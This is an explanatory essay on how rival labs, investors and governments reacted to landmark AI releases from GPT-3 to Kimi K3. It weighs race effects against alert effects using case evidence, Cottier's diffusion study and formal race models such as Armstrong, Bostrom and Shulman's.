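# How rival companies and investors respond to landmark AI releases

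## The releases and the question

Since 2020, a handful of companies have trained artificial intelligence (AI) models that write prose, answer questions and produce code. Occasionally one of them makes a landmark release, publishing or launching a model that changes what informed outsiders think AI can do, earn or cost. The audience for such a release includes the other frontier labs (companies that train models at or near the highest capability of their time), their investors, and governments.

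A release can push rivals and investors to move faster, spend more or take more risk than they otherwise would, which is its race effect. It can also bring extra attention, oversight or restraint from governments, which is its alert effect. Some people in the field think labs should show dangerous capabilities early so that governments recognize the danger in time to act. Whether that is good advice depends largely on whether alert effects or race effects dominated after the landmark releases so far.

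### Seven releases

Five companies made the releases in the table below. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) and introduced the chatbot ChatGPT in a short post (OpenAI, 2022). Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, announced its first assistant in *Introducing Claude* (2023) and a far more capable model in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Google put Gemini 3 into its search engine on the first day, and its chief executive, Pichai, wrote the opening note of the announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The other two companies are Chinese. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a hedge fund, announced its R1 model in a one-page note (DeepSeek, 2025), and the start-up Moonshot AI set out its case at greater length in *Kimi K3* (2026).

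| Release | Date | What outsiders received | Purpose the company gave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | A research paper | To test whether a much larger model can learn tasks from a few examples | Brown and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | A free chatbot | To collect users' feedback | OpenAI |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 14 March 2023 | Two assistants, for customers who requested access | To widen use after a closed trial with partner firms | Anthropic |
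| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | The model itself, free to copy, plus a chatbot and a paid service | To strengthen the open-source community | DeepSeek |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 18 November 2025 | A model inside Google's search engine, app and developer tools | To make AI helpful for everyone | Pichai |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | Access for launch partners and over 40 other organisations only | To find and repair flaws in critical software | Anthropic |
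| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | A chatbot and a paid service, with the model itself promised by 27 July | To offer an open model near the frontier | Moonshot AI |

### How the models work and reach their users

All seven are large language models, which take some text and predict the words or tokens (pieces of words) most likely to come next, as the Banca d'Italia economist Taboga explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Repeating that step produces a sentence, a program or a legal summary. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

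Scaling means increasing the size of a model, its training data and the computation used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how scaling affects the loss, a number that is high when a model predicts the next token badly. The loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. It is proportional to N^(−α) for some small positive α, so each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by the same fraction, 10^(−α). Similar laws held for data and computation, some across more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the depth or width of the network mattered little. A lab that trusts such a curve can estimate how much a bigger budget will reduce the loss before spending the money, but it can't use the curve to predict which skills will appear or whether anyone will pay for them.

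Labs let outsiders use a model in different ways, and the choice affects how much a rival learns. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to a model on the lab's computers and get text back. The lab keeps the weights and can change the terms or shut a customer out. OpenAI opened an API on 11 June 2020 with GPT-3 among its models, at first as a free two-month private trial, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI said it chose an API partly because it could respond to misuse more easily than with an openly released model, to which nobody can adjust access. It repeated this reason years later in a comment to a US government agency. OpenAI also said it wanted revenue to pay for its research.

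A lab that releases open weights publishes the model's trained numbers, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and often adapt it. Taboga adds that "open weights" does not necessarily mean the lab has released the training data, the source code or the full development process. A working service also needs serving capacity. Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity.

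### Four kinds of news

News of feasibility is news that a method works. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 by keeping the basic approach of GPT-2 and applying what they called "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier non-sparse language model. Given a few examples in its prompt, it scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, which beat or matched systems trained specially for that test under the same closed-book conditions. Participants in a workshop on the model found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). This is about the most useful thing a competitor can learn, because it turns a research problem into a problem of money, chips and engineers. Part of this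 was already known, because Kaplan and colleagues had published their curves four months earlier, so careful readers of those curves had less to learn from GPT-3.

ChatGPT brought news of demand, meaning evidence that people will use or pay for a product. The technology was only modestly new. OpenAI had adapted it from a model that finished training in early 2022, using nearly the same methods as for an existing sibling model. The number of users surprised people. According to reporting that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his weblog, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached one million users within five days, and OpenAI learned about the demand at the same time as its rivals.

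News of cost is news that something can be done for less money, as with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output. In Taboga's comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview was priced at $60, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also put the cost of training the underlying base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was about $79 million. The efficiency claims came mostly from DeepSeek itself, and analysts later doubted them. Those doubts matter less for the study of reactions, because rivals and investors act on what they believe at the time.

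Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public and instead gave it to organisations that maintain critical software.

Real releases mix these kinds of news, and outsiders can misread the mix. On launch day, Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that Kimi K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost", which is news of cost. The same article noted that K3's price was close to that of Anthropic's mid-tier models. Taboga then compared the cost of running one standard set of tests and found K3 only 29% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, partly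 because K3 uses so many tokens to reach an answer. He read the release as announcing one more credible supplier at the existing price. That is closer to news of feasibility, since it showed that another company could catch up. Moonshot AI published the weights later that month, but K3 carried less news of danger than its general scores suggested. The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) that K3's hacking skills lagged far behind the frontier in a British test.

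### What a rival can do

The simplest response is to bring forward a launch or a training run. A rival can also copy, either by rebuilding a published method with its own data and chips or by training its model on the outputs of the other company's model, which is called distillation. DeepSeek expressly permitted distillation of R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude at industrial scale through fraudulent accounts, an accusation that Taboga describes as contested.

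Moving staff tends to leave written records. The best-known kind is the code red, an internal order to set aside lesser work and respond to one competitive threat. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports two, one at Google after ChatGPT and one at OpenAI after Gemini 3. Changes in prices or openness are even easier to see from outside, because customers notice them. After R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that his company had been on the "wrong side of history" over open-sourcing its technology, and OpenAI later turned towards an open-weights model (Fortune, 2025).

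Cutting review matters more for safety than any other response, and it is the hardest to document. A company may shorten its tests, overrule its reviewers or accept a flaw that would have stopped the launch a month earlier, but outsiders rarely see its original schedule. Competition does not always lead companies to cut review. Google launched Gemini 3 into a crowded market but held back the model's enhanced reasoning mode for further safety evaluation.

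Investors respond by buying and selling shares, funding new companies, and financing capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips).

### Telling a response from a coincidence

AI companies release models so often that almost any launch comes soon after another company's. To say that a release caused a rival's action is to say that the rival would have acted differently without it. Nobody can directly observe what the rival would have done, but answering four questions provides some evidence.

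1. **Did the action come after the release?** This rules causes out and proves little else, because other things happen in the same days. Taboga declines to treat the share-price falls around Kimi K3 as its effect, in part because the US–Iran war escalated again in the same window.
2. **Do documents from inside the company name the release as the reason?** A memo written at the time is worth more than an interview given years later, though managers also invoke a competitor to push through what they already wanted.
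3. **Was the work already under way?** Altman's code-red memo, two weeks after Gemini 3, promised a new reasoning model for the following week, according to Goldman. OpenAI can hardly have begun that model in response to Gemini 3.
4. **Did others without the same exposure do the same?** If companies with nothing to lose from the release acted alike, a common cause such as cheaper chips becomes more likely.

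An invented case shows how the answers combine. On 1 March a company called Alder launches a model that interprets live speech, and on 20 April its competitor Birch launches one too. In a memo of 4 March, Birch moves sixty engineers off a mapping product and gives Alder's launch as the reason. The dates and the memo are both consistent with Birch responding to Alder. But Birch's planning papers from the previous autumn show a training run that ended in January and a launch set for 20 September. Alder's launch therefore did not cause Birch to build the model, and at most caused it to move sixty people and launch five months early.

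Then there is Cedar, which sells the same kind of model to a single court service under a ten-year contract and stands to lose no customers to Alder. Cedar also launched ahead of plan, by two months, because faster chips had reached the whole industry in February. If the chips saved Birch the same two months, Alder's release accounts for the rest:

(5 months early at Birch) − (2 months early at Cedar) = 3 months

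If Birch also cut its safety tests from six weeks to two and blamed Alder for this in its memo, the race effect includes added risk as well as speed.

The subtraction works only if Cedar did not react to Alder, but Cedar's managers also read the news. If Alder's success made them speed up too, three months is an underestimate. This problem is serious when the news is that something is feasible, because it reaches every lab at once and leaves no unaffected company for comparison. The comparison is more reliable when the news is about demand, since the pressure falls mainly on companies that sell to the same customers.

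### Warnings and ordinary launches

The same test applies to governments. A law that follows a release may have been in draft for years, and a ministry may have acted because of an election. Even when both effects are established, they are hard to compare, because race effects are measured in months and dollars, and alert effects in laws, new offices and mandatory tests. It is more practical to ask whether anything a government did after a release restrained the specific things rivals had started doing because of the release.

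The evidence is also limited because neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek launched its model as a warning. OpenAI asked for feedback on ChatGPT, while DeepSeek advertised R1's performance, permissive licence and low prices. Both releases bear on the question only by analogy, as cases in which rivals and governments suddenly learned something about AI. The analogy is fairly good for feasibility, because a rival can learn that a method works from an alarming demonstration as well as from a product. It is poor for demand, because rivals can learn little about what the public would pay for from a model the public cannot use. The rush after ChatGPT may therefore have been larger than the one a deliberate warning would cause.

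Mythos Preview comes closest to a genuine warning. Anthropic kept the model from general release, described the danger in detail and was discussing it with US officials. But Anthropic's motives were mixed. In the same announcement, it set a price for participants once their free credits ran out and presented the model's hacking ability as another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

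## The argument that showing a capable model will alert governments

People who argue for showing a dangerous capability early are guessing that officials will act sooner if they have watched a model do something alarming than if they have only read about it. AI labs have published parts of this argument since 2019, but they have rarely given it as the reason for a particular release.

### What the labs said, and when

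OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), signed by Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and five colleagues, says this was because people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The seven also wanted to give the AI community more time for discussion, and they asked governments to consider monitoring AI's effects on society and measuring how its capabilities progress. However, the announcement does not claim that OpenAI built or announced GPT-2 in order to send governments a message.

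OpenAI later moved away from the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems generally smarter than humans) would arrive in one sudden breakthrough, and it reinterpreted its caution in withholding GPT-2 in light of that change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, one of the seven, objected that OpenAI had already followed the gradual approach by releasing GPT-2 in stages.

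The recorded argument inside OpenAI for GPT-3 was about lead time. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted to scale up the language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Ellen's essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* quotes Hao at length and lists three rationales from Amodei's circle: that progress was inevitable, that a lead would leave time to make the models safe, and that using the available hardware now would prevent a more abrupt jump later. Alerting governments isn't on the list. Ellen admits that the essay is not a balanced analysis, and a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of its factual claims were wrong and that Hao was unreliable on the company. Still, a critic collecting Amodei's justifications would have had good reason to include a wish to alert governments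 if there had been evidence of one.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition gives policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and "to put regulation in place". Slides on the US Department of Energy's website repeated the passage in October 2023. Altman was defending a policy of deploying ever stronger models in steps, and he didn't describe any one model as an alarm. He wrote the essay after ChatGPT's launch, so it can't document why OpenAI launched ChatGPT. On launch day, OpenAI said it was releasing ChatGPT to get users' feedback, and no known document from the time gives alerting governments as another reason.

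Anthropic came closer to this argument in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, six days before it announced Claude. The company wrote that if making advanced AI safe turned out to be impossible, its role would be to gather evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. It expected that only work on large models could yield "compelling evidence" that future ones were dangerous. That is a reason to train and study a powerful model, but Anthropic said it aimed to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing them, and it had kept Claude from the public in 2022.

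Amodei has since warned governments mostly in words. His written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023 described long-term risks from systems that might be misused or make catastrophic mistakes (Amodei, 2023), and he gave another warning in a January 2026 essay meant to wake humanity up. In June 2026 he cited Mythos Preview as proof that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence. That statement, written two months after the model's release, was about what the model had shown and does not establish why Anthropic built it.

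### The five premises

No lab has set out the whole argument in order. Assembled from these texts, it needs five premises.

1. Argument alone does not move governments.
2. A working model does.
3. Governments moved in this way will restrain development and not join the race.
4. The oversight gained outweighs the time lost to faster rivals.
5. No quieter showing would have served.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%.

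### Argument against demonstration

Governments have acted on argument before. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about a bomb that nobody had built, and the Manhattan Project followed. It cost 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). But Einstein could point to Hitler, and people who warn about advanced AI have had no comparable enemy to cite. Anthropic conceded that its own expectations might sound "implausible or grandiose", and added that people tend to be bad at recognising exponential growth in its early phases. Clark's essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", in *Import AI 410*, discusses people who go into AI policy because they believe that powerful systems could end the world.

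Senators heard Amodei's testimony eight months after ChatGPT had made AI a daily news story, so it can't settle the matter. The premise is most believable in a weaker form, that arguments are slow to persuade officials who don't already feel threatened.

Whether a working model is a better warning depends on what it shows. GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and sometimes it described fires burning under water. An official could have seen it as a threat to public debate or as a toy. Willison (2024) recorded that in June 2024, more than five years after OpenAI first asked governments to measure AI capabilities, Clark still stood by the request. A popular chatbot has a different weakness as a warning, since officials can learn very little from its popularity about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

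These objections apply to poor demonstrations, but some demonstrations are better. When a model finds real flaws in software, as Mythos Preview did, officials can ask their own experts to check the findings.

### Restraint or a national race

Officials who learn that a model is dangerous usually also learn that it is worth having. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, who wants restraint, calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to impose any restraint on it. A month later, after governments had watched more than three years of landmark releases, an Anthropic spokeswoman told *Time* that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, while discussion of safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level, according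 to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026).

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that even a very frightening demonstration would stop a race. In standard investment theory, a player who faces a serious, irreversible mistake should wait. But when the winner of a race gains a large advantage, waiting is less attractive because the player might come second. Waiting also doesn't protect the player from a catastrophe that strikes everybody. The players in the model therefore race however large the catastrophe is.

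Other theorists reach the opposite result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the belief that a country does best by racing whatever its opponent does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the prize may be smaller than the racers suppose, that racing increases several risks, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

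The effect therefore depends on which lesson officials draw. A demonstration that mainly shows what a model could do for an army or an economy makes racing look better, while evidence that a model could harm the country that owns it makes a mutual halt look better, provided the rival government believes the evidence too. Labs send both messages. For example, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for an organisation that would enable the world to slow frontier development when needed, and then lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals.

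### Months of law against months of development

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a lab has a model that no outsider has seen. If the lab doesn't show it, governments will have a binding law in force in month 36 and rivals will reach some dangerous capability in month 40, so the law will have four months to take hold before it is needed. If the lab shows the model now, alarmed governments will bring the law into force in month 24 and excited rivals will reach the capability in month 30, which gives the law six months.

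| Case | Law in force | Rivals reach the capability | Law's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shows the model | Month 36 | Month 40 | 4 months |
| The lab shows it now | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| The lab shows it now and rivals react more strongly | Month 24 | Month 25 | 1 month |
| Another lab shows it three months from now | Month 27 | Month 33 | 6 months |

If showing the model brings the law forward by twelve months and rivals' development forward by ten, the law's head start grows by two months. If rivals speed up by fifteen months instead, the head start shrinks by three. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on the difference between two large numbers, and nobody can measure either one well in advance.

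The sum also gives all laws equal weight. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI advances extremely fast while legislation moves very slowly, often for good reasons. He favours starting with transparency laws, which would supply the evidence for binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves hardly any time to pass those binding rules. If only transparency laws exist when the capability arrives, the head start in the table offers much less protection than it seems to.

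Governments that legislate hastily out of fear may also pass bad laws, and those laws may last. Clark warned in 2024 that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give up powers once they have them.

A supporter of showing a model early can answer that having no public demonstration is worse, because the law might then not arrive in month 36, or ever. That is a fair point where no legislature is working on the problem. It is weaker where bills are already moving, because the only benefit is then the months by which the demonstration speeds them up.

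### "Someone else would have shown it soon"

Labs accused of speeding up a race often reply that another company was about to do the same. If this is true, it reduces both the harm and the benefit attributable to the release. In the last row of the table, another lab shows an equivalent model three months later, and governments and rivals react the same way, but with a three-month delay. The law's head start is six months in either case. Our lab therefore neither reduced nor increased protection, and it can't take credit for the law if it denies responsibility for the race. It did bring everything forward by three months, which leaves less time for any safety research that doesn't depend on legislation.

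One way around this is for the first lab to show the model differently than the second would have. It might describe the model's dangers or give access only to defenders, where the second lab would have put it on sale without comment. The benefit then comes from how the first lab shows the model, and the lab has to defend that.

People usually cite GPT-2 to support the claim that others were close behind. OpenAI said at the time that some researchers could reproduce its results. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated the model in August 2019, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done so. When OpenAI published the full version that November, it noted in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that other developers had released larger models since August.

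All of this happened after the announcement, however, so it shows how quickly others could follow once they knew the method worked, but not when they would have tried it unprompted. For the much costlier step to GPT-3 and beyond, Hao concludes that other companies and investors did not fund scaling without reservation until ChatGPT. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If that is roughly right, the defence fails for those releases, and both the harm and any benefit were large.

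### The race model

The table counts months, but a race can also lead teams to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams give up to finish first.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

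Now let every team know every capability, which the model calls public information, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team. Armstrong and his co-authors state that the leader's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. They give the reason in two sentences. The steps behind it are short:

1. The leader chooses safety s. The second team starts Δ behind, so it can overtake only by accepting a safety level below s − Δ.
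2. If it overtakes, its expected payoff is therefore just under s − Δ.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which gives the second team an expected payoff of s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can thus take precautions up to Δ/e. Any more would make it worth the second team's while to cut corners and win.

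If enmity is 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.6 chooses safety of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If the leader then publishes a paper that teaches the second team most of what it was missing, and the advantage falls to 0.2, safety also falls to 0.2. The risk doubles to 80%, although nobody's attitude to danger has changed. If enmity is 0.5, the same paper takes the leader from complete safety (0.6/0.5 is above the cap of 1) to safety of 0.4.

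A release can also have the opposite effect. Suppose both teams wrongly believe the advantage is 0.2 and act on that belief. If a demonstration then reveals that it is 0.6 without showing how to close the gap, the leader can raise safety from 0.2 to 0.6. The original model does not include mistaken beliefs, but economists have studied why firms might reveal their strength. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites earlier work in which firms disclose results to signal their strength or to make risk-averse competitors leave. This is harder for an AI lab, because news that a capability is feasible shortens the lab's lead as well as revealing it.

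New entrants can also raise the risk. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula for public information gives a 67% risk of disaster with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five tend to be closer in capability. In this model, a release that persuaded three more companies to try would make disaster more likely even if the existing competitor learned nothing from it.

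The model does not include a government. It counts only the disadvantages of showing a capable system early, and it assumes one prize and one winner. That assumption may fit a race to superintelligence, but it hardly fits companies selling chatbots side by side.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

Armstrong and his co-authors also compared public information with cases where each team knows only its own capability and where no team knows even that. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives the following risks of disaster.

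| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. In the first row, secrecy about rivals is safer than openness. Under secrecy, a team knows only its own capability and takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. Under openness, even a strong leader takes risks if a strong rival is close. In the second row, where enmity is lower and skimping on safety gives a larger advantage, openness is safer than secrecy.

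Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed one assumption. In the earlier model the higher score always wins, whereas research involves luck. They wrote the first team's chance of winning as

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where k is capability minus safety and m is decisiveness, the degree to which small leads settle the race. When m is 0 each side has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the result returns to Armstrong's, including safety of Δ/e for the leader.

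Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted a case with enmity at 0.9, in which openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. At that value, a state ahead by 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. When m is lower, openness is safer because states that discover a wide gap compete less, which outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close. The old conclusion that information is a hazard therefore holds for bitter races in which a small lead is nearly decisive. Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will believe m is high when they expect fast progress and feel sure of the method. A landmark release tends to produce both beliefs.

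The three economists and political scientists give historical cases that fit this pattern. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States learned that it was narrowly behind and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Khrushchev claimed a wide lead in missiles without demonstrating one, hoping to make the Americans give up, but they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases make the mechanism easier to believe but don't test it.

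If the loser of a race also deploys a risky system, its carelessness adds to the danger, and each side has less reason to be careful. This is closer to the AI industry than a race with one winner. In a model by Stafford and others, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that a wide gap can make a race more dangerous.

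### Whether a quieter showing would do

A lab that wants to alert officials can show them its model privately. In May 2019 OpenAI published a smaller version of GPT-2 and shared the two largest with partners in AI and security. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. Officials with that access would not need a public launch to learn what a model can do. Private demonstrations can change minds. Hao reports that in April 2019 OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the one holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI, and that he came round just enough for the deal to proceed.

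Gates was one person weighing one investment, but a law needs a majority of legislators. Most of them will never attend a closed briefing, and public concern may be what makes them act. Altman's essay stresses that people should personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems. Outsiders also can't check a secret demonstration, so a sceptical official may suspect a sales pitch.

This argument is a good reason to tell the public that a danger exists. It is a weaker reason to publish methods or open a product to everyone, because a lab can have an independent body test the model and report the danger without doing either. Even such a report would risk encouraging imitators, since those who copied GPT-2 needed only a paper, a small model and the news that the large one worked.

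## GPT-3 and the labs that built similar models

GPT-3 showed rival labs how much scaling alone could achieve. It had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, took over 100 times as much computation to train and learned from about 50 times as much text. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, compares it with QANTA, a trivia-answering model from 2014. A team of five trained QANTA for that one task on questions from quiz tournaments and wrote an algorithm that arranged the words of each sentence into a tree. GPT-3's team of 31 used no such algorithm. They trained a general-purpose network on over 20,000 times as much text, and it learned to answer trivia, translate and correct grammar.

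Connor Leahy, a researcher who worries about the risks of AGI and later tried to reproduce GPT-3, told Shevlane that people in the field had considered scaling silly and not what real researchers did. He thought OpenAI had destroyed a snobbery that had usefully slowed progress. Outside the labs, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) also took GPT-3 as evidence for scaling, and wrote that the course of the 2020s would depend on how much people invested in it.

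### A dull paper and a popular demonstration

OpenAI's researchers didn't want GPT-3 to attract much notice. An employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said they had thought it responsible to release "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and interdisciplinary analysis. They didn't display samples of the model's writing prominently, and OpenAI published no blog post to introduce the paper.

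The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020, and until 11 July Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. Then people with early access to the API began posting what they had made with it, and searches peaked in the week of 19–25 July. Twitter posts mentioning the model rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The posts that drew the most engagement showed GPT-3 writing working software.

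GPT-3 was the same model in May and July, so the jump in attention came from people seeing it work. OpenAI had built the API in early 2020 as an internal research tool, but staff then noticed that it might make a product. Selling it would also show Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and later licensed GPT-3, that the company could earn money. But selling the API required publicity, which undid the researchers' attempt to be discreet about the model.

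Public attention doesn't necessarily change what a rival lab does. Researchers at Google and DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, could read the GPT-3 paper in May, so if the July publicity mattered there, it probably mattered most to the managers who approve budgets.

### Cottier's case studies

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, is the most detailed account of what other developers built after GPT-3. Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022. He studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", which he defined as dense networks (every parameter takes part in every prediction) trained to predict text using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³. He drew on public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom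 had experience developing large language models.

He acknowledges that many of his estimates span a factor of ten, that the cases come from one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He also relies on Shevlane's interviews for events inside OpenAI, so agreement between the two works on those events adds little evidence.

The table gives the main models that followed. Only some of them meet Cottier's definition.

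| Model | Developer | First made public | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | 11 | None for the full model |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 12 | None |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 18 | None |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 | Anyone |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 22 | None |
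| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 25 | Anyone |

DeepMind responded to GPT-3 faster than the date of its public announcement suggests. Fortune (2021) reported when DeepMind announced Gopher that the model, with 280 billion parameters, was larger than GPT-3 and significantly more accurate on many tasks, particularly questions about specialised subjects. But DeepMind had trained Gopher over 920 hours in November and December 2020, then kept it private for a year. Cottier therefore says that a better model than GPT-3 existed after seven months. Anyone relying on public announcements in the summer of 2021 would have missed the most important response to GPT-3.

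Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests, which only just met Cottier's standard for an equally good model. Rethink Priorities estimates that the computation for its final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because of better chips. Even so, as far as Cottier could tell, no university, state lab or independent group had built a GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after the GPT-3 paper. For most developers, the main obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of engineers.

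Google and DeepMind already had both. In Cottier's judgement, they lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that scaling would improve them so predictably. GPT-3 influenced these two labs almost entirely by showing what was feasible.

### How early GPT-3 came

To estimate what GPT-3 changed, Cottier first asked when people in the field would have expected such a model. He combined three estimates of how early it arrived.

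| Basis of the estimate | Months early | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training computation | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| The upper edge of that growth | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 10.9 |

The 25 months are a weighted average of the delays Cottier found by extending five trend lines until they reached GPT-3's level of computation. The line he trusted most covered only language models. It grew about sixfold a year and would have reached GPT-3's level in October 2021, 17 months after the paper. The other four lines gave delays of 9, 22, 33 and 75 months. The 75-month delay comes from very noisy data and has a weight of only 0.1, but it accounts for 7.5 of the 25 months.

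Cottier points out that an average trend is a poor guide to when the model that uses the most computation will appear, because language models often used about ten times what the trend predicted. Google's chatbot Meena did so in January 2020, using over a third as much computation as GPT-3. Cottier therefore looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation, which was late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. He considered this method less rigorous but closer to the real question, and gave it half the weight.

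The remaining estimate comes from an offhand remark by a researcher at an AI safety lab, who thought GPT-3 had probably led other labs to pursue large models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

The total of 11 months is sensitive to the weights. Equal weights would give 13 months, while the upper-edge method alone gives 2. Cottier's 90% interval runs from 5 to 17 months, and it is probably too narrow. He allows each estimate a margin of 10 months either way. If their errors are independent, the combined margin is

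√[(0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²] ≈ 6 months

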